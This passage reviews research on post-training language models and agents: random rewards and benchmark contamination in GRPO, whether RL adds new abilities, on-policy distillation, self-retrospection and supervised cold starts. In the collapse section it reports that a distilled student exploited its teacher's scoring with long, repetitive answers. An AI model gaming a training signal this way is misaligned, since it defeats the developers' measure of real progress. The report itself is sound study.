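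Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before RL, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 95%. Making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points to 64.4% without any training, while training on random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

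Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards reinforce a model's existing habits because of clipping. Without it, random rewards would push each token up as often as down, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The usual clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token that starts at 0.90 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08. A token that starts at 0.10 reaches it at 0.12, after which upward pushes stop but downward pushes continue. Clipping therefore pulls back unlikely tokens but not likely ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose reliably and varied by chance between runs.

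The effect depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Models also differ in how well they tolerate partly wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, close to its 75.9% with clean rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Tolerance also varies by subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, but got worse on graph problems when 50% or more were wrong.

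### Contamination of Qwen2.5

Qwen2.5's pretraining data very likely included MATH-500 problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

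Wu and colleagues also replicated the main effect, with random rewards raising Qwen's MATH-500 score but doing little for Llama or harming it. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the effect. However, the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500, so this experiment alone can't rule out the explanation based on reasoning habits.

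*Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues' completion test is consistent with this. Given 60% of each problem as a prompt, the same Qwen model could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from 2025. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so ten points amount to three problems, and this evidence is suggestive at best.

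Later papers have not settled the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends the effect by arguing that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's training data, but Wu and colleagues' objection is about the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall, but it counts any question the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it needs to show. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that contamination is not the whole explanation. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied them. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Random tokens have no answers to remember, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour that the updates could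 reinforce.

Contamination and the reinforcement of old habits probably both contributed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argue that RL gains of this kind should at least exceed those from better prompting, which requires no training. The findings don't show that correct rewards work the same way. Correct rewards gave larger gains, also helped Llama and OLMo, and kept a clear advantage on AIME 2025. Under correct rewards, Qwen used more code at first, then less as its reasoning in plain language improved.

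Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested whether a model can improve just by making its likely answers more likely. They used the same RL software with two rewards: correctness, and the probability that the original model gave to the answer. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, training on correctness ended at 66.9%. Training on probability peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, because the most probable answers tend to be very short. On harder competition problems, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on correctness consistently beat even the best checkpoint trained on probability. Making likely answers more likely therefore can't alone account for what RL does. However, these are pass@1 scores, which don't show whether training on correctness produced any solution the original model could never have found.

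### Evidence from agents

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the first direct test on agents, a small one, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 200 questions. On test questions that required two searches, with the second query depending on the result of the first, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original model on a single attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained agent's advantage therefore appeared and grew with more attempts, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

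Those totals reflect five questions gained and one lost. If RL had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, each of the two models solved three that the other missed. The study is a reason to look further but can't establish much by itself.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide much broader evidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game; DeepCoder-MT, programming problems where the agent sees test results and can resubmit; BFCL, a test of tool calls; and InterCode-SQL, database queries. The trained agents outperformed the original models at every k tested, up to 128. The result also held with two other RL algorithms, on command-line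 tasks, and with two models outside the Qwen3 family.

The advantage depends on how many turns the agent gets. The next table shows pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO.

| Task | Full turn limit | With 25% of turns | With 50% of turns | With all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3% → 28.7% | 49.1% → 55.1% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0% → 29.2% | 43.5% → 48.0% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
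| BFCL | 24 | 3.0% → 2.5% | 15.6% → 17.6% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1% → 23.1% | 28.8% → 32.2% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, RL did not improve performance on any of the four task sets and somewhat reduced it on three. This limit makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but every programming problem can in principle be solved in one turn, and the trained agent still lost almost five points on those problems.

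To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the trained agent and the original model in the same intermediate states and sampled 16 next actions from each. They could score the actions on two tasks, using the exact value of each action in FrozenLake and the share of tests passed in DeepCoder-MT. The trained agent chose better actions than the original in only 42.8% of states in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. Some of the other states may have been ties, but the trained agent's actions were no better on average either.

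After an error, the result reversed, and the trained agent chose the better step in 65.7% of states in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. From those states, it also finished more tasks than the original agent, 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT. The researchers introduced these errors by making a bad move or having a small model damage the code, so the errors may differ from agents' own mistakes. On BFCL, however, the errors came from the agents' own rollouts, and the trained agent corrected 41.4% of failed tool calls, against 27.2% for the original.

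RL can also improve early steps if they matter to the reward during training. In the standard runs, the agent always had the full number of turns, so it could recover from a poor first attempt. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the DeepCoder-MT score with a quarter of the turns rose from 29.2% to 38.1%, above the original model's 34.0%. The score with all turns also rose slightly. Accurate rewards for individual steps also helped on FrozenLake.

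Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a related result at far larger scale, with average and best-of-k scores rising together throughout RL, both on held-out tasks and on the company's own benchmark. Cursor infers that RL increased the range of correct solutions the model could reach. Unlike Yue and colleagues, Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, which makes overfitting less likely. But best-of-k also rises at small k when a model only becomes more reliable, and Yue and colleagues found coverage losses only at large k. Cursor's results are therefore good evidence against a trade-off between average and best-of-k scores at the k it used, but weaker evidence that RL created new abilities.

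### How small changes compound

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a long task can turn a modest change in behaviour into a large difference in pass@k. Suppose that on a 100-step task, an agent makes a mistake on 10% of steps before RL and recovers from half of its mistakes. It gets through each step with probability 0.95 and finishes the task 0.6% of the time. Now suppose RL raises its mistake rate to 11% but also raises its recovery rate to 70%. It then gets through each step with probability 0.967 and finishes 3.5% of the time.

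On one attempt, the two agents differ by only 3 percentage points. With 64 attempts each, the trained agent succeeds on about 90% of such tasks and the original on 32%. An experimenter who stopped at 64 would see the gap widen with the number of attempts and might conclude that RL had taught the agent something new. With 1,000 attempts, the original would reach 99.7% and the gap would almost disappear. Recovery also takes extra turns, so a tight turn limit would remove most of its benefit, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

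By contrast, base models already solve many short problems often enough for a few hundred attempts to reveal what they can do, so the curves can cross within that range. On this account, Yue and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues could both be observing RL make existing behaviour more reliable, but at different distances from the point where more attempts stop helping. Zhai and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They found that their trained agent mostly shifted probability among strategies the original model already had.

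Zhu and colleagues support the compounding argument with a likelihood analysis on command-line tasks. The original model assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly as high a likelihood as its own. But over a complete successful rollout, the trained model's log-probability exceeded the original's by about 228, which makes that exact rollout extremely unlikely under the original model. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two models that differ a little on each token will differ enormously over thousands of tokens, even if they differ only in style. The original model could also solve the task in another way.

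The evidence so far supports the sceptical view of how RL works, but that view is a poor guide to how useful RL is. Nobody has shown that RL taught an agent a step its starting model could not take. But an ability that appears once in tens of thousands of attempts is useless to someone who needs a bug fixed, and RL can make it work regularly.

Researchers could test whether RL also teaches new steps by collecting recent tasks that a trained agent solves but its starting model fails in all 1,000 attempts. They would save the environment at many points along each successful rollout, remove the trained agent's written reasoning, and let the starting model try to finish from each point. If the starting model's success rate rises gradually from earlier to later points, it could already take each step, and RL made the whole chain more likely. If it fails 1,000 times from one point but succeeds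 easily from the next, it practically never finds the step between them. Many such jumps would be strong evidence that RL had taught something new. Training a second agent with a reward only for well-formed tool calls would show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

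## The view that imitation and distillation can do most of the work

If RL mostly makes existing behaviour more reliable, a laboratory might get the same result with much less trial and error. It could fine-tune a model on good rollouts from a stronger system, or have the stronger system correct the model's own output token by token. Agents trained without RL support this view, as do experiments in which distillation matched RL at a tenth of the cost. The main objection is that someone usually had to run RL to produce the teacher.

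### Agents trained without RL

*OpenSeeker-v2* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter search agent on 10,600 rollouts, without RL. It built each training question from a large network of linked sources and discarded rollouts that needed few tool calls, so the remaining ones averaged about 65 steps. The agent scored 46.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba model of similar size whose training included continued pretraining, SFT and RL, scored 43.4%. The fine-tuned agent also beat Tongyi DeepResearch on three other benchmarks, by 1.7 to 11.4 points.

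Among coding agents, *SWE-Lego* (2026) reached 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 18,000 rollouts. FrogBoss, which adds RL to the same base model, solves 54.6% according to a comparison by Song and colleagues. The two teams used different data and harnesses, so the 2-point gap is weak evidence for or against RL.

Neither result is an ablation. Du and colleagues showed that good data can beat a competitor's whole pipeline, but did not show what RL would have added to their own agent. *ExecCritic* (2026), *Glasseek* (2026) and *VGR-Searcher* (2026) did add RL to a fine-tuned agent. The table also includes the search agent WebSailor-V2, from Du and colleagues' comparison, and the smaller SWE-Master model, from *SWE-TRACE* (2026).

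| Agent | Task | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExecCritic* | Writing a test that fails before the official bug fix and passes after it | 39.6% | 62.2% |
| WebSailor-V2 | BrowseComp | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| *Glasseek* | BrowseComp | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| SWE-Master, 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| *VGR-Searcher* | Average of ten image-and-text search tests | 66.2% | 68.9% |

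RL helped in every row, but the *Glasseek* team's first RL run lowered the BrowseComp score by 8.5 points because long searches overflowed the context window. The score rose only after the team let the agent compress its history during training and also changed the algorithm.

*VGR-Searcher* has the fairest comparison, because it also used the RL questions for SFT, adding a teacher's rollouts on them to the fine-tuning data. The extra SFT improved results on one of three benchmarks and worsened them on two, and RL scored 2.0 to 3.7 points higher than it on each. Although all three differences favor RL, none is convincing on its own, because the standard deviation between evaluation runs was as high as 4 points.

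### How on-policy distillation works

SFT on a teacher's rollouts trains the student only on situations the teacher reached, so after its first mistake the student may be in a situation the training data doesn't cover. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a classical result that, in the worst case, the performance lost to small imitation errors grows with the square of the number of steps. Long agent tasks are therefore especially vulnerable to this problem.

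On-policy distillation trains the student on its own rollouts instead. The steps below follow Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 guide with experiments.

1. The student attempts a task, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the rollout in a single pass, without generating anything. This yields the probability the teacher would have given to each of the same tokens in the same place.
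3. The training code sets the advantage of each token to

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

4. The usual policy-gradient update raises the probability of tokens the teacher favours more than the student does, and lowers the others. The updated student then attempts new tasks.

Suppose the leap-year agent starts editing a test file when it should open the parser. It gave the first token of this edit a probability of 0.60, and the teacher gives it 0.06, so the token's advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3. Later the agent sensibly reruns the tests. It gave the token for that choice a probability of 0.2, and the teacher gives it 0.6, so the advantage is +1.1. If the rollout had failed, GRPO would have given both tokens the same advantage, −0.58.

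This advantage, averaged over the student's own choices, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The method needs no verifier and works on unfinished rollouts. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu put the formula into its existing loss for reasoning RL and cut the group size to 1, since it no longer needed to compute a group average.

The formula uses only the token the student sampled. A negative advantage discourages that token without identifying a better one. Song and Zheng explain that the update mostly raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely, so a good token with a very low probability gains little. DeepSeek also found that this single-token estimate was noisy and often made training unstable. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it therefore compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, more than 100,000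 at each position.

### Why a score for every token is cheaper

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, whether the rollout has 500 tokens or 50,000, while a teacher model scores every token. To measure the difference, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's score on AIME competition problems in under 10 steps. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute than RL.

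The Qwen team's own figures also support this view. Starting from a fine-tuned model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, RL took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6%, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Both experiments used single-turn mathematics, so they don't show how large the saving would be for agents.

### Merging specialists and restoring lost skills

DeepSeek-V4, *Kimi K3* and GLM-5 all use distillation at the end of training, when the teachers already exist and copying them is quick. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that adding more teachers takes little extra compute, because a single teacher scores each rollout. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging just two experts, one for agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety.

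Thinking Machines Lab showed on a small scale that distillation can recover lost skills. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat, which lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using ordinary chat prompts, brought the score back to 83%. The model's accuracy on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%.

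Distillation alone tends to limit a model to the level of its teachers. Solar Open 2's developers deliberately accepted this limit when they distilled twelve specialists without any reward for correct answers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports an example of the limit on four synthetic reasoning tasks. Distillation quickly approached the specialist teachers' average score of 44.7 and then levelled off, while RL on all four tasks together improved slowly and ended at 47.7. This is a hard case for distillation, since the experiment was about learning from weaker teachers. A hybrid that kept the reward from a verifier, but amplified the part of each update that agreed with what the teacher had learned, scored 58.8. This suggests that the best use of a teacher may be alongside RL.

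### Training a model on its own explanations

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra information, such as a solution or feedback, and the student learns to match its predictions. Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses a form of this method, according to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). However, self-distillation can make a model worse at some tasks. In *ACLArena* (2026), one version raised a model's score on multi-step search from 25.0 to 38.0 but lowered its score on a telecom customer-service test from 45.9 to 21.7.

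*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. The agent attempts a software task, then writes four explanations of the attempt, each covering an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and any correction. Ordinary SFT then trains the model to predict these explanations, with the attempt kept in context but excluded from the loss. In later attempts the agent neither writes explanations nor sees the old ones, so any benefit must come from the updated weights.

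The baseline was GRPO, run on the same model (Qwen3.5-4B) with the same number of GPUs. Both methods used 767 problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, a selection that favours GRPO. The paper gives two different scores for the new method on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

| | Starting model | Retrospection | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.2% | 49.2% (20 updates) | 48.0% (40 updates) |
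| SWE-bench Pro | 23.9% | 26.8% or 29.0% (20 updates) | 25.3% (40 updates) |
| Time for 40 updates | – | 4.32 hours | 8.30 hours |
| Attempts for 40 updates | – | 6,035 | 11,576 |

The gap on SWE-bench Verified is six tasks out of 500, so I would call the scores tied.

The time saving is clearer. Retrospection reached 49.0% after 1.29 hours. With the 9-billion-parameter version of the model, it scored 58.8% in 1.93 hours, while GRPO scored 55.8% in 5.33 hours. Light and colleagues put the cost of the 40-update GRPO run at $500, which implies about $260 for 40 updates of retrospection.

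The method worked equally well when the model never learned whether its patch had passed the final tests, which is useful where no verifier exists. But Qwen2.5 also improved when trained with random rewards, so some of the improvement here might come from any further training on the model's own writing about code. Training on explanations of unrelated attempts would be a good control.

Light and colleagues also trained on single tasks that the starting model had failed 64 times out of 64. The success rate rose to 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. This is an advantage over GRPO, which gets no signal from groups where every attempt fails. But it doesn't show a new ability, because a model that already had those success rates would have a 32% chance of failing all 64 attempts on the first task and a 12% chance on the second.

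### Limited generalisation

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, used GRPO to train three mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B, then distilled each into a fresh copy of that model. On easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B, and their teachers 11.4 points below. Students distilled from several teachers lost 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for RL on the mixed data. On this evidence, distillation does less damage than mixed RL, which supports DeepSeek's choice of distillation.

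The way Wang and colleagues grouped the tests exaggerates the losses. A test counted as familiar only if every specialist kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so at least one specialist got worse on every test in the other group. A second experiment, with the larger Qwen3-32B as teacher, is more persuasive. The teacher generally beat the student on the hard problems too, but the student still ended 3.0 points below its starting score on them.

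Skills learned from separate teachers also failed to combine. One student improved at both coding and long documents but scored about the same as the original model on coding questions that involved long documents. A stronger teacher and broader training data together eliminated the losses on unfamiliar tests, so the problem may be the narrow distillation data more than the method.

### Collapse and unhelpful teachers

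On-policy distillation can reward a student model for repetitive text that its teacher almost never writes. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-4B into the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher gave higher advantages to these long, repetitive answers. This is a counterexample to Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the distillation signal is "unhackable" because a student can score well only by doing what the teacher considers likely. A likely reason for the result is that once a passage has begun to repeat, the next repetition is easy to predict.

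The training loss fell normally throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. Excluding answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.1 points, and running SFT first also reduced the problem.

Successful distillation had the same limit that Yue and colleagues found for RL. Distilling an RL-trained teacher into a different student raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%, but the advantage over the undistilled student disappeared by 256 attempts. After extra sampling and manual checks, Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the distilled student could solve.

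A stronger teacher doesn't always help, either. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, compared teachers for the same students at two sizes. RL-trained models of the student's own size produced large gains, while larger models with higher benchmark scores produced little improvement. The RL-trained teachers' strongest corrections fell more often at the start of sentences and on decisions about how to proceed, while the larger teachers' strongest corrections fell more often on technical details such as digits.

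### The cost of the teacher

The best teachers in that comparison were trained with RL, as were most teachers in the published pipelines, including DeepSeek's specialists, Moonshot's nine experts and most of Zhipu's earlier checkpoints. SFT data can also depend on RL, since Zhipu used RL-trained experts to improve the rollouts on which it fine-tuned GLM-5. Thinking Machines Lab describes RL as a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut for learning a strategy once someone has found it. In its experiment, the 10 steps of distillation required 70 steps of RL first, so producing a single model took more training in total than RL alone.

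Distillation saves money when several students share a teacher. If the teacher costs $T$, distilling one student costs $D$, and running RL on that student would cost $R$, distillation is cheaper overall once the number of students exceeds

$$n=\frac{T}{R-D}$$

With the Qwen team's figures for $R$ and $D$, a teacher that cost as much as one student's RL run would recover its cost with the second student. A teacher ten times as expensive would need twelve students. For a laboratory that can download a suitable teacher, $T$ is close to zero, which helps explain why distillation appeals to smaller groups. Retrospection avoids this cost because it has no separate teacher.

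### What an equal-compute comparison would hold fixed

Estimates of how much compute on-policy distillation saves can vary severalfold depending on what is counted. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that it needed 9 times less compute than further SFT, counting arithmetic operations and leaving out the compute used to generate the SFT data. The saving was about 18 times when measured in GPU hours, and about 30 times when generating the SFT data was included.

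A fair comparison of training methods for agents would start every method from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks, harness, context limit and tuning effort. Each method would get the same total budget, covering discarded rollouts, the machines that run the environments, and the teacher's scoring. Researchers would report results with and without the teacher's training counted in that budget. They would repeat each training run several times and compare scores at several budgets, since distillation may be ahead at small budgets and RL may overtake it at larger ones. They would also test on unfamiliar tasks and with many attempts per task, because distilled students have shown weaknesses there.

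Light and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of imitation and RL for agents. They used the same model, problems and hardware for both methods, and neither method relied on a teacher. However, they tested only software tasks and two small models, and GRPO, the RL method they used, is only one of several.

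## Whether an agent needs supervised training first

All five laboratory pipelines compared earlier include supervised training before RL, so the need for some of it is close to settled in practice. Researchers disagree more about the cold start, which is the SFT done just before RL. In some experiments it adds eight points or more to the final score, and in others the agent ends up better without it.

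The best-known example of skipping supervised training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a pretrained model. It learned to solve competition mathematics, but it answered in a single response without tools, and its reasoning was often hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a cold start, which is supervised training on a small set of examples before RL.

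### Why RL may have nothing to reinforce

An agent has to keep writing tool calls that its harness can parse. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search agents under a rule that ends a rollout at the first malformed call. Suppose a model under that rule formats 80% of its calls correctly, each task takes 20 calls, and the model would solve 30% of tasks if its formatting were perfect. Only 1.2% of rollouts get through all 20 calls, so the success rate is about 0.35%, and 97% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. If SFT raises correct formatting to 99% without making the model any better at the task itself, the success rate rises to 25% and only 11% of groups contain no success.

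*ReasonSTL* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to translate plain language into formal logic, uses a single pass of SFT mainly for this purpose. The problem is milder in harnesses that return an error message and let the model try again.

A model can also stop making tool calls even though it formats them perfectly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a code interpreter to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained to reason at length, and ran RL without a cold start. The model scored well from the start but hardly used the interpreter, and its tool calls gradually fell to zero, even though the reward included a small bonus for them. GRPO can't reinforce a behaviour that almost never appears in a group. SFT on tool-using rollouts fixed this and greatly improved RL's results, although the model still only matched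 one that had started without the long-reasoning training. *ImagineAgent* (2026) describes a similar decline in a vision agent, whose developers then ran SFT before RL.

A cold start doesn't guarantee that RL will work. Yu and colleagues' weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, still earned an average reward near zero after SFT, because most of the RL problems were too hard for it. It improved after they removed the problems it solved in all or none of eight attempts and adjusted the mix of difficulties. Easier tasks can therefore partly replace a cold start.

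### Agents trained with and without a cold start

Three studies compared RL alone with SFT followed by RL on tasks that involve tools or an environment. *DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images with visual tools, and *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) trained web research agents.

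| Study | Model size | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, ALFWorld | 7B | 95.7% | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| *Think, Look, and Revise*, CVBench | 3B | 77.9% | 75.3% | 83.8% |
| *DeepResearch-9K*, Qwen2.5 | 3B | – | About 12% | Over 20% |

Scores were about eight points lower without the cold start in each study. In the first two, SFT alone beat RL alone. But these two studies suit a cold start unusually well, because both require a way of working that the model had probably not learned before. The ALFWorld agent, for example, acts in up to four copies of the same environment at once, which it learned from about 500 rollouts written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. Its RL stage lasted only 125 steps, and a longer run without SFT might have closed some of the gap.

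In *DeepResearch-9K*, however, Llama-3.2-3B trained with PPO and no cold start scored 22.5%, the highest result of any combination tested. The benefit of a cold start measured on Qwen therefore doesn't carry over even to another model of the same size in the same training framework.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports a clearer case against the cold start. Its 7-billion-parameter search agent first learned a fixed workflow from 600 rollouts. SFT slightly lowered the agent's average accuracy, and after identical RL it still scored below an agent that had skipped SFT. However, the cold start made training more stable and reduced early breakdowns. The model had generated the 600 rollouts itself, and they were filtered for correct answers and format. They therefore probably contained little that it could not already do, whereas the successful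 ALFWorld agent had a much stronger teacher.

In software work, SFT seems to help less once a model has already had some. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains agents in repeated rounds of SFT and GRPO. In each round, it compares SFT alone, GRPO alone and the combination, all starting from the same checkpoint. In the first round, SFT alone did better than GRPO alone on SWE-bench Pro, but neither matched the combination across coding and terminal tasks. In the second, GRPO alone came close to the combination, while SFT alone fell behind. The combination gained only 1.5 points on SWE-bench Pro in that round, with standard errors above one point, so the differences are small.

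"Without SFT" can also be a misleading label. Most of these experiments start from released models that have already been fine-tuned to follow instructions and often to use tools, so they test whether an additional round is needed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead started RL from a base model. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) gives Qwen3-8B a supervised cold start but begins RL on the newer Qwen3.5-9B directly from its released version. The cold start trained Qwen3-8B on successful rollouts from up to 1,000 software and research tasks. Before any RL, this raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 8.6% to 11.2% and on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, from 12.7% to 16.4%.

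RL can improve a released model without an extra round of supervised training first. In *SETA* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-8B's best run on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.6% to 12%. The Endless Terminals project also ran RL directly on an instruction-tuned model.

*T1* (2026) reports that, for a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks, SFT added 5.6 points and RL then added another 14.6. Like the SWE-Master scores, these gains don't show what RL would have achieved without SFT.

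### Model size and unfamiliar tests

The most direct evidence on model size comes from a study of mathematics in Swahili, and a study of medical images compares results on familiar and unfamiliar tests. Both test SFT before GRPO on questions that a model answers in one response, and neither trains a tool-using agent over many turns.

In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 to solve school mathematics problems and explain the solutions in Swahili. The reward was zero unless the response followed a fixed format. They tested each model on 250 problems.

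| Qwen3 model | Before training | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO | Difference from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 40.8% | 51.2% | 57.6% | +6.4 points |
| 14B | 52.8% | 53.6% | 65.6% | +12.0 points |
| 32B | 32.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% | +2.0 points |

Lundin and colleagues suggest that the largest model could pick up the output format during RL, while the smaller ones needed SFT to learn it first, but they did not test this explanation. The effect was also largest at the middle size, so it doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so only the 14B difference is clearly larger than sampling noise. Each score also comes from a single training run, so the standard errors don't include variation between runs. These results don't establish a size above which SFT stops being useful.

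The medical study suggests that SFT may reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions from three medical image datasets, then tested them on held-out questions from those datasets and on five unfamiliar datasets. For Qwen3-VL-8B, adding SFT before GRPO raised accuracy on the familiar datasets from 29.1% to 33.5%. On the unfamiliar ones, it lowered accuracy from 28.5% to 24.8%, slightly below the model's 25.6% before any training. The same change raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 0.6 points on familiar data and lowered it by 1.5 points on unfamiliar data.

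Nearly all of Qwen3-VL's gain on familiar data came from one dataset of pathology images, which suggests that SFT taught it that dataset's reasoning style. Jung and colleagues dropped the SFT cold start from their main recipe for this reason.

The ALFWorld results are a reason not to assume that a cold start hurts agents in the same way. It raised success after RL from 88.6% to 98.6% on familiar kinds of task, and from 91.8% to 97.8% on held-out unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar tasks are still household chores in the same text world, a much smaller change than a new kind of medical image. An experiment that fine-tuned an agent on bug fixing and tested it on data analysis, for example, would be closer to the medical comparison.

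### Which rollouts to imitate

The quality of a cold start depends on its examples. One easy way to make them is to take a written solution and replace a step, such as a long calculation, with a tool call and its result. Yu and colleagues compared this stitched data with rollouts in which a model actually used the tool from start to finish. They fine-tuned two models on each kind of data and tested them with a code interpreter on AIME 2025, averaging over 32 attempts per problem. They also reported scores for the same models without additional SFT as a baseline.

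| Model | No additional SFT | Stitched rollouts | Real rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.3% | 3.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.6% | 5.2% | 18.2% |

Qwen3-4B performed worse after training on the stitched data than with no additional training. Pass@32 was also much lower with stitched data (22.2%) than with real rollouts (72.9%). Yu and colleagues argue that stitched examples show what a tool call looks like but omit the reasoning that leads to it and the recovery when it fails.

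Some of the gap may have other causes. The stitched examples came from an earlier project, ReTool, while Yu and colleagues collected the real ones themselves, so the two sets may also differ in their problems and writing. The scores were also measured before RL. After SFT on stitched data and then RL, ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on AIME 2024, almost the same as the 72.6% of Yu and colleagues' final 4-billion-parameter model. It was well behind on AIME 2025, at 54.3% against 70.0%. Stitched data is therefore probably a worse starting point, but it doesn't prevent RL from working, at least in a larger model.

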